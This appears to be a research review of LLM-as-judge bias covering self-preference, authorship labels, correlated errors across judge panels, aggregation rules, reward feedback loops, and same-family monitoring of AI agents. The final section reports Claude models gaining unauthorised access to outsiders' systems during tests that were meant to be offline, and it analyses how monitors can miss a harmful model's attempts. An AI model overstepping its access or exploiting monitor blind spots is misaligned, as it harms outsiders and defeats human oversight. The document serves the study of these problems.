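Work labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than work labelled as another model's, and the true source made no significant difference. Compared with the scores they gave without labels, six of the ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more for work labelled as another model's.

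The effect also appeared in research proposals that the models wrote themselves, after a model outside the panel had evened out their style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24. The label also lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so its effect is not just general leniency.

These results show that even a false belief about authorship can change a verdict, but not that judges form such beliefs without being told who wrote the work. Panickssery and colleagues had already swapped labels in 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but only on one of two sets of news articles.

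### The case for and against hiding names

A label can also affect scores through the reputation of the model it names. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) labeled texts with the names of real models, sometimes the wrong ones, and found that the label "Claude" raised scores whichever model had written the text, while "Gemini" lowered them. False labels shifted the judges' preferences by up to 50 percentage points and could reverse a ranking. These results strongly support blind judging, especially since removing a name takes almost no effort.

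Hiding the author is harder in some uses of judge models, such as self-refinement, where a model writes a draft, criticises it and then improves it. If a developer tells the model that the draft is its own, the review may be kinder than the draft deserves. Chae and colleagues warn about such set-ups but haven't tested them.

Outsiders may also want proof that the judging was blind. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes locking each verdict cryptographically before the candidates' names are revealed, so that the judge's operator can't change it after seeing them. But the paper warns that a judge might still infer who wrote an answer from its style.

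Anonymised scientific papers can still reveal who wrote them. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), a Qwen model named the right author of an anonymised paper 42% of the time, compared with 11% for people. The 42% figure doesn't transfer directly to judge models, because human authors may be easier to tell apart than language models that learned from much of the same text.

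The main argument against relying on blind judging is that it probably won't remove self-preference. The bias appeared even though most of the experiments on it already hid the authors' names, and in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues it was slightly smaller when the names were visible. Hiding names does remove the effects of reputation and explicit labels.

Researchers have had little chance to run such experiments in sport, because skating judges can see who is performing. Blurring the skater's face on video would hardly help, since judges could recognise a programme the skater has performed all season.

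In blind judging, an organiser hides the candidates' names from the judge model but can still publish every verdict with the names of the judge and the candidates, so outsiders can look for bias. Skating's secret marks instead hid the judges' identities from the public.

### Hiding the style as well

If style reveals the author, an organiser could try to disguise that style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose one of four options and gave a short reason. The study focused on harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, and counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

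In one experiment, another model replaced two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms, which was enough to make judges choose the correct answer more often. The table shows the results for four judges added to check the main findings.

| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer, before | After | Recognised its own answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
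| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Worse writing doesn't seem to explain the change. People who compared 500 answers before and after the swaps found no difference in quality, and the swaps affected judges much less when the altered answer came from another model.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker recognition, but the table only modestly supports that explanation. Before the swaps, Mistral seldom recognised its own answers, yet it chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time. After the swaps, its recognition fell by about one point, while its accuracy rose by almost seven. Familiarity could also explain the improvement, because a synonym the judge would not have chosen makes the answer less predictable to it.

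A judge's own answer is often correct, so a remedy that makes the judge less likely to favor its wrong answers may also make it less likely to favor its correct ones. Across both kinds of case, the swaps raised accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest.

The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The judges identified their original answers as their own more often than before, and also chose them more often when those answers were wrong.

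Familiarity alone can't explain this. The paraphrase should have made the rival's answer more predictable to the judge and therefore more attractive, but the judge favored it even less. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the style is the same, the judge relies on which answer it considers correct. It chose option B when it answered the question, so it identifies the answer defending B as its own. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that a judge's paraphrase may be less convincing than the original when the judge disagrees with the answer.

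In another test, the researchers paired the judge's reasoning with the rival's correct answer, and the rival's reasoning with the judge's wrong answer. The three strongest of the five main judges became more likely to choose the correct answer, which suggests that they favored reasoning in their own style even when it supported an answer other than their own.

A complete disguise is therefore impossible on questions like these, because the organiser can reword an answer but must keep its conclusion, which is what the judge agrees with. Whether this counts as favouritism is debatable, since a skating judge who sincerely holds an unusual view of good technique will prefer skaters who share it, whatever their country. The distinction matters little for automated oversight, because a model that treats its own mistake as correct will miss it when checking the work, whether or not the author is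 named.

Disguising the answers also failed to reduce bias in a test of preference leakage. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers by models it had influenced with answers by other models, and used human verdicts as the standard. Their measure of bias was 17.8 for the original answers and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Adjusting GPT-4's scores for a bias estimated from separate examples reduced it to 7.3. Zitzewitz proposed a similar correction for sports judges, in which a judge's habitual bias is measured and subtracted.

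### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most of these studies changed several things at once. Replacing words with synonyms makes a text less predictable and harder to recognise, and training a student model on a teacher model's answers changes the student's style and content. A cleaner experiment would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

Computer programs would suit this well, because a researcher can rewrite a program in many ways and check that it still passes and fails the same tests. Mahbub and Feng already did this to disguise authorship, without measuring perplexity, and found that the judges' accuracy improved or stayed the same. A researcher could take programs by the judge and by other models and make two versions of each, one predictable to the judge and one not. If familiarity explains self-preference, the judge should favour the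 predictable versions equally, whoever wrote the original. If it still favours its own programs at equal perplexity, familiarity isn't the full explanation. Adding true and false author labels would show how much of the remaining preference depends on the stated author.

St. Amand and colleagues trained models to identify a rival's text as their own, which probably also made the text more familiar to them. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train a judge to continue the rival's text without ever mentioning who wrote it. The text would become more predictable to the judge, but the judge would have no reason to identify it as its own. The judge should then start to favour the rival if familiarity causes the bias, but change little if recognition does.

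Shared training data explains where a resemblance comes from but not how it affects the verdict, so preference leakage needs a slightly different experiment. Researchers could repeat the work of Li and colleagues and measure the judge's perplexity for every student's answers. If a judge no longer favoured its student among answers that it found equally predictable, familiarity would account for the leakage. If the judge still favoured its student, the student might have picked up its teacher's opinions as well as its style, and rewording the answers would not remove the opinions.

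## Experiments with panels of judge models

If one judge model favours its own answers, an obvious remedy is to add judges that don't share the preference. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three small models from different developers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R. It compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. The panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, and cost between a seventh and an eighth as much.

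In one part of the study, the judges marked answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect by comparing them with a reference answer, and the majority decided. The table shows agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
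| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions, but it was barely ahead of its own best member on two and slightly behind on the third. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its instructions. When the researchers told it not to overthink the comparison, its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725, level with GPT-3.5. The panel had a clearer lead at ranking models on Arena-Hard, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the one from human votes, compared with 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

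The panel was also more even-handed. On one set of harder questions, each candidate that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. Across candidates, the gap between the panel's scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 when GPT-3.5 judged alone.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli tested a larger panel of nine judges from seven families: two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right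 answer.

On MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for the effective number of votes then gives:

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=\frac{9}{4.128}=2.18$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The judges never saw each other's votes, so they can't have been conforming to one another as gymnastics judges do. All nine gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them, or 9.1%. Independent judges of the same quality would be wrong on about 0.02% of the items they labeled unanimously.

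The next table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with a simulation of independent judges. Kohli added a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which the judges choose the better of two answers, because this is closer to what judge models usually do.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
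| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

The simulation gave each judge its own typical mistakes on easy, medium and hard items, so the shortfall isn't simply due to some items being hard for every judge. Three levels of difficulty are crude, but even with ten, difficulty explained only 13.5% of the MNLI shortfall.

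Some of the shared errors are debatable, because on the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of the people had given the panel's answer. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

People did better on this measure. Ten human labels were worth 5.79 votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the same hundred people's labels that defined the right answer, which may inflate the human results.

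Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and making the judges' output more random left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94. Newer models don't seem to help either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* used 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on samples from the same three datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

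### Cleverer ways to count the votes

Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting the votes. The established Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone. It beat an unweighted majority vote by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, closing about a tenth of the shortfall, but did 1.3 points worse on MNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires knowing some of the right answers, never gained more than 0.2 points. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

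*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) had slightly more success by using more of each judge's output. A judge model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the method combines these probabilities with weights that vary by answer. It beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 tests, but the average gain in rank correlation was only 0.039, and the best way of combining judges depended on the task and the judges.

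Changing a panel's members may help more than changing their weights. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and looked for the best replacement of one or two members. In all eight cases, a replacement made the judges' errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges removed ranked among the top six for accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strongest judges made the same mistakes, so adding a second one helped little. However, the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, and gains this small might disappear on new ones.

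### One judge's favouritism and everybody's mistakes

Kohli doesn't think these results contradict those of Verga and colleagues, because Kohli compared a panel with the best judge and says they compared theirs with the average judge. But their main comparison was with GPT-4, which wasn't on the panel and did badly on their questions. Their figures for the panel's members mostly fit Kohli's finding, since the panel and its best member scored almost the same on the factual questions.

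A panel can still be the sensible choice because nobody can tell which judge is best without trusted answers. The best judge also varied in the table from Verga and colleagues, where Haiku was the best panel member on two sets of questions and Command R was the best on the other.

The two studies also concern different kinds of error. Using judge models from different developers reduces the effect of one judge's favouritism, but it can't remove an error that all the judges share, such as a bias towards long answers. Kohli's correlations suggest that judge models have many errors in common.

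In a study of image captions, Koyama and colleagues tested how well combining judges reduces favouritism. They formed a panel of five judges, with weights fitted to human ratings, and measured its preference for each model's captions on the same scale as that model's preference for its own. GPT-4o's preference for its own captions was 1.08, while the panel's preference for them was 0.23. For the captions of InternVL2.5-8B, the most biased judge, the model's own score was 3.03 and the panel's was 0.34.

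The panel's score for LLaVA-OneVision, one of its own members, was −0.90, meaning it rated that model's captions lower than other judges did. It agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on one benchmark (56.4 against 56.1) and less on another (59.0 against 61.5).

### Excluding related judges

Recusal removes a related judge's vote instead of diluting it. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well language models conduct legal consultations, uses three judge models and drops any judge that comes from the same company as the model being graded.

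Under this rule, different candidates face different panels. Suppose judge A usually marks 3 points high, judge B marks accurately and judge C marks 3 points low, and none shows favouritism. Every candidate deserves 80. A candidate with no ties to the judges gets an average of 80. A's relative faces only B and C and gets 78.5, while C's relative faces only A and B and gets 81.5. Recusal has created a 3-point gap between two equally good candidates. The organiser can prevent this by subtracting each judge's usual leniency first. But judges also differ in what they like, and Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition can change results even when no judge is related to a candidate.

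Pairwise judging needs a wider rule that excludes the judge from every comparison involving a relative, because a vote for the relative is also a vote against its rival. In a ranking, removing only the judge's placing of its own answer would still let it place close rivals too low, the same loophole that the French judge's marks exposed in the 2026 ice dance. The rule also has to cover siblings, because in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, a model's sibling seems to have favoured that model's answers almost as much as the model itself did.

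The safest panel has no ties to any candidate, like the neutral panels in gymnastics finals. Such a panel is hard to assemble for a general leaderboard because the candidates usually include models from all the leading developers.

Any such rule depends on knowing which models are related, and the developer's name isn't enough to establish that. Molmo-7B-D, one of the models that Koyama and colleagues tested, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, but its language component is a Qwen model from Alibaba, so a rule based on company names would let Qwen judge it. The LLaVA models are easier to trace because their developers published how they made them. LLaVA-NeXT reuses the part of LLaVA-1.5 that connects images to language, and LLaVA-OneVision learned from descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model wrote. Most commercial models have no such public record.

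Developers who train their own model can check whether its training data ties it to a judge. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. They tested whether any of five candidate judges favoured its own model family or the source of the training data, by comparing each suspect judge's marks with a control judge's. They flagged none, but their rule required a statistically clear difference in the expected direction, so it could miss a small bias.

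An organiser without such records could look for judges whose errors are unusually similar, which might reveal ties that the models' names don't. In Kohli's results, the three most similar pairs were all models from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.564). The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437. Similar errors aren't proof of favouritism, though, since two judges can misread the same questions without preferring each other's answers.

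### Balancing the families

Another option is to keep the related judges but include only one from each family. If four judges each add 4 points to their own family's answers, the average score of every family on the panel rises by 1 point and the ranking among those families stays the same.

The cancellation fails for a candidate whose developer has no judge on the panel. No judge favors that candidate, so it finishes 1 point behind equally good rivals. The cancellation also fails when some judges are more biased than others, as they were in the medical study. On that panel of eight, GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking would raise its own answers by 2.94/8 = 0.37 positions in the overall average, while Qwen 3.8 27B's ranking would raise its own by 0.04.

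Balancing a panel across model families does little to reduce shared mistakes. When Kohli cut a panel of nine judges to the best one from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes on MNLI fell from 2.18 to 1.93. A typical choice of seven judges from the nine had 2.09 effective votes, so the smaller panel size explains only about a third of the fall. Kohli attributes the drop to the best judges failing on the same hard items.

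### Medians and trimmed means

No published experiment seems to have measured how much a trimmed mean or a median reduces judge models' preference for themselves or related models. In the closest experiment, *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the marks from real panels of three judges and compared ways of combining them.

The researchers replaced randomly chosen marks with zeros, the right score mirrored across the midpoint of the scale, random extremes or numbers far off the scale. Zeros occur naturally when a program can't read a judge's output. This happened to 33% of the smallest judge's verdicts on one benchmark, though the average across judges was 3.4% there and 0.6% on another.

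Each judge marked several qualities at once, so the researchers favoured the geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance from all the judges' sets. When they replaced 30% of the marks with random extremes, one panel's typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean, on a scale from 0 to 4. The advantage was small when they used zeros or mirror images of the marks instead. When no marks were replaced, the geometric median was slightly less accurate than the mean, with an error usually about 1% higher and never more than 6.4% higher.

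The median protects a panel's score only when most of the marks are good. If each of three judges independently has a 30% chance of giving a bad mark, at least two marks will be bad in 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22% of cases, and the median will be unreliable in those cases.

Acharya and colleagues also tested taking the ordinary median for each quality separately, which handled extreme scores about as well as the geometric median. With three judges, the median is the mark left after dropping the highest and lowest, so this also tested the trimming used in sports. For larger panels, they tried the trimmed mean only on simulated data.

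Favouritism is usually too subtle to produce an extreme score. In the earlier example, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answer 2nd, and the other seven judges rank it 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 4th, 4th, 5th and 6th. Without Sol's vote, the mean, the trimmed mean and the median are all 4. With it, the mean improves to 3.75 and the trimmed mean to 3.67, while the median stays at 4. Trimming increases Sol's influence here because another judge also ranked the answer 2nd, so one 2nd-place vote remains after trimming and counts for a sixth of the average instead of an eighth.

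Two unreliable judges on a panel of five can still move the median within the range of the honest judges' scores, as the two allied judges did in the earlier five-judge example, but they can't push it outside that range. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which takes the median of five judge models to score medical answers for harm, is therefore only partly right to argue that two unreliable judges can't corrupt the result.

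*DLawBench* uses the median when all three of its judges are eligible. A check of 168,383 scores found that in two of its categories, more than half of the scores would have changed by over 0.05 under the mean. The choice of rule therefore matters, but the check can't show which rule is more accurate because it had no correct scores for comparison. When recusal leaves two judges, *DLawBench* takes their mean, which is the same as their median. Excluding a related judge from a panel of three therefore also removes the median's protection against an outlier.

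Kohli's results already cover shared errors. With only two options, the median verdict is the majority verdict, and majority voting did much worse than it would have if the judges had voted independently.

### Correcting each judge

Sports economists have proposed measuring a judge's bias and subtracting it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, attempt something similar without any human verdicts. Their method starts from Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players. After each comparison between answers by models *i* and *j*, the rating of model *i* changes as follows:

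$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(r-p),\qquad p=\sigma(R_i-R_j)$$

Here *r* is 1 if the judge chose model *i*'s answer and 0 if it didn't, *p* is the probability of a win that the current ratings imply, and *K* sets how much one result counts. With *K* at 32 and two equally rated models, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. UDA changes this in four steps:

1. The judge writes its own answer to the question.
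2. A program turns this answer and the two candidates' answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and style, and measures how similar they are.
3. A small neural network uses these measurements to choose a new *K* for the comparison and a value *s* between 0 and 1 that replaces *r*.
4. The program updates the ratings. If the network chooses a *K* of 20 and an *s* of 0.6, model *i* gains 20 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 2 points instead of 16.

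Training adjusts the network's choices so that each judge's ratings move closer to the average of all the judges' original ratings. This average is used in place of the gold judgment.

Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 verdicts, with ten models as both judges and candidates, and tested it on 100 new questions that people had also judged. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Disagreement between judges fell by 63%. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

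The plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. Averaging is therefore the better choice for anyone who can run all ten judges, and UDA is mainly useful for improving a judge that will be used alone. All these correlations are imprecise because there were only ten candidates to rank.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting the judge's verdicts. In the published algorithm, *s* replaces the verdict, which isn't among the network's 4,617 inputs. If the program works as described, the judge influences the new ratings mainly through the answer it writes, and the network predicts how the panel would judge the two texts.

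Agreement among the judges was also a poor sign of success. When Zhang and colleagues removed the judge's own answer from the inputs, the judges agreed slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, below its starting value. The researchers call this a "false consensus".

The danger is greatest for a judge that is right when the others are wrong. Suppose four judges overrate a long answer by 2 points and a fifth rates it correctly. The average error across all five is 1.6 points. If a correction moves every judge halfway to the average, the four judges' errors fall only to 1.8 points, while the fifth's rises from 0 to 0.8. The total error stays at 8 points but is now spread across all five judges. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of their method, the total error never rises, but it falls only when some judges err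 upwards and others downwards. They acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

*VoirDire* (2026) tests judges by changing features that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's length or formatting, while trying to preserve what the judges are supposed to assess, rather than by relying on their agreement. If the scores change, the judges are responding to the feature, even if all the scores change in the same direction. The method then combines the judges' assessments so that these reactions have less influence. Compared with other ways of combining judges, it raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points on yes-or-no and preference tasks, and cut the average error of numerical scores by up to 26.8%. It can only correct for features that someone has thought to vary, and a shared preference for a certain kind of argument would be much harder to isolate than a preference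 for bullet points.

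## Judge models in use: leaderboards, training and monitoring

Most judge models in everyday use get no such correction. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as rewording the question or asking it several times. These fixes make the judge's verdicts more consistent but do little about self-preference, because the verdicts all still come from the same judge.

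### Who judges the leaderboards

A review that Ansari and colleagues cite found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical benchmarks and that some models grade their own outputs. Judged sports generally don't allow competitors to score themselves.

General leaderboards try to avoid self-preference. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2.0 and AidanBench are run on the assumption that leaving the judge model out of the ranking solves the problem. This reverses recusal, because the organiser excludes the candidate and keeps the judge. The exclusion covers only the judge itself, so other models from its family and models trained on its answers stay in the ranking, although judges seem to favour both.

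Some developers now train small specialised judges instead of prompting a large general model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, report that such judges perform better for their size and are less prone to common biases, and ask how well they perform as the models they grade change. It is also harder to avoid having a specialised judge grade related models. The judge may be related to both the model it was built from and whichever model wrote its training examples, and a leaderboard that lists only the judge's name identifies neither.

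### Judges that make the same mistakes as the candidate

Excluding a judge's known relatives would not remove the bias if judges also favour unrelated models that resemble them. To test this, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of resemblance that didn't depend on names or ancestry. The rate at which two models agree is unsuitable, because accurate models often agree even when they have nothing else in common. If two models are each right on a random 90% of questions, they will both be right on about 81%.

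Their measure, called CAPA, compares the agreement between two models with the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement, or how often the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it gives the options. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

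Suppose each question has ten options and both models give the right one an average probability of 70%. Unrelated models would agree on the right option 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on a wrong one 0.3 × 0.3/9 = 1% of the time, so *c*_exp is 0.5. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A score of zero would mean the models agreed no more often than chance predicts. Kohli's error correlations are based only on whether each judge was wrong, whereas CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

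Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families graded 39 models on 8,707 exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate the model was and how similar it was to each judge. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

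Some of this correlation is justified, because a good judge will resemble good candidates. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all nine remained statistically significant. The four smallest judges all had correlations of at least 0.60, and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest, so the larger judges were generally less affected.

It is debatable whether this is favouritism, though the judge passes the wrong answer either way. The judges had to rely on their own answers, so a judge whose answer was wrong would pass any candidate that gave the same one, and candidates similar to the judge would give it more often. A judge with no preferences that compared each answer with its own would produce the same pattern. Goel and colleagues also point out that they have shown a correlation, not a cause.

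The problem may be getting worse. Goel and colleagues took 130 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

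CAPA's sensitivity to confidence could contribute to this. Two identical models score 1 if they are always certain, but only 0.16 if they always put 70% on the right option and 30% on the same wrong one, because drawing from those probabilities often gives different answers. Models that become more confident can therefore look more alike. But other measures of similarity showed consistent trends, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

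These were open-weight models from early 2025 or before. Panels that included 2026 models were still worth only about two independent votes. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and others of more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

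### When a verdict becomes a reward

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists two uses of judges' verdicts in training: as rewards and to filter training data. In both, a small preference can grow from one round to the next. Suppose a model writes half its answers in a style the judge prefers and half in another style, and the answers are equally good in both. The developer has the model write two answers to every prompt and trains the next model on the one the judge picks. When the two answers differ in style, the judge picks the one in its preferred style 60% of the time.

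In the first round, both answers are in the favoured style for 25% of prompts, and the styles differ for 50%. The share of winners in the favoured style is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55%. If the new model reproduces that mix, the second round starts at 55% and ends at 0.55² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 60%. In general, if *x* is the current share and *q* is the probability that the judge picks its favourite style, the next share is:

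$$x'=x+(2q-1)\,x(1-x)$$

The table also shows how often the same judge would prefer the new model to the original one.

| Stage | Answers in the favoured style | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50.0% |
| After round 1 | 55% | 50.5% |
| After round 2 | 60% | 51.0% |
| After round 10 | 89% | 53.9% |

To the developer, the model appears to improve every round, even though the judge's preference stays the same and the answers get no better. Two rounds produce a gain of about one point, roughly the gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0. The gain would grow faster if the newly trained model replaced the previous judge and the favoured style was more familiar to it. If *q* were 65% in the second round, the share would reach 62% instead of 60%.

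Reinforcement learning can be even more sensitive. One widely used method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If a judge gives four equally good answers 8.0, 8.0, 8.2 and 8.2, the average is 8.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the answers get rewards of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Scores of 6, 6, 8 and 8 would give the same rewards, so a tiny preference between otherwise equal answers counts as much as a large difference in quality.

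Real differences in quality work against this. If the other style is better and the judge picks it more than half the time, *q* falls below 0.5 and the favoured style dies out. Tests with checkable answers also help, because a program that fails its tests gets no reward however highly the judge rates it.

There is little experimental evidence for the loop. The closest test of a second round is the inheritance test by Li and colleagues, in which a judge's bias carried over to students of its student without growing. But the judge didn't choose between answers from one generation to the next, and that selection drives the growth in the example.

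In some systems, models already do the work, judge it and help set the standard for checking the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studies agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) that improve themselves. Every agent and judge in it ran on one of two versions of a single company's model. According to the paper, this makes it impossible to separate the flaws of judge models in general from those of that family. The judge was checked against labels for 54 code samples. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39.

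Similarity is also a drawback in training, because a model learns less from a teacher that makes the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested this by having small models that had learned a task label examples for larger ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy was 75.1% before this training, compared with 79.2% for their small teachers. After training on the teachers' labels, the larger models reached 82.5%. Gains tended to be larger when teacher and student were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was strong (−0.85), but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for the accuracy gap between teacher and student.

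The students learned some of what their teachers knew. The small teacher answered some questions correctly that a larger model still got wrong after training on the correct answers. The teacher's student got 42.2% of those questions right. This gives a developer a reason to look for a teacher or judge outside its own model family, even if it doesn't care about fairness to competitors.

### Models that monitor their relatives

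The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

The monitor often belongs to the same model family as the agent. The developer's own model may be the strongest available, and sending internal records to a competitor would expose its research. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a large example. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, then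 had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others that were similar or worse.

Four incidents are too few to show how good the reviewer is. A reviewer that missed 30% of such cases would still find all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴), if the cases were independent. These four were probably alike, since all came from tests built by the same outside partner.

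An earlier search missed one of the four because of an overlooked set of records, not because of leniency. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 records but left out a set in which the models also had internet access. It found that set while preparing material for a review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, before METR had read anything.

It is unclear how well the evidence on self-preference applies to monitoring, because most of the experiments described earlier used written answers, whereas a monitor reads long records of actions and looks for something rare. The experiments closest to monitoring are the coding tests by Pombal and colleagues, in which most judges were more lenient towards their own failed programs. Monitoring could also fail because of shared mistakes, since a model that misses a problem when it takes an action may miss it again when it reviews that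 action.

This affects a common argument for relying on monitors. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues, among other things, that a model trying to cause harm would probably make several attempts, and that monitoring would probably detect at least one. If a monitor has a 30% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, it will detect at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time. But if 10% of such models misbehave in a way that the monitor never recognises, the overall chance of detection can't exceed 90%, no matter how many attempts each model makes. Panels of judges are limited in the same way when the judges share errors.

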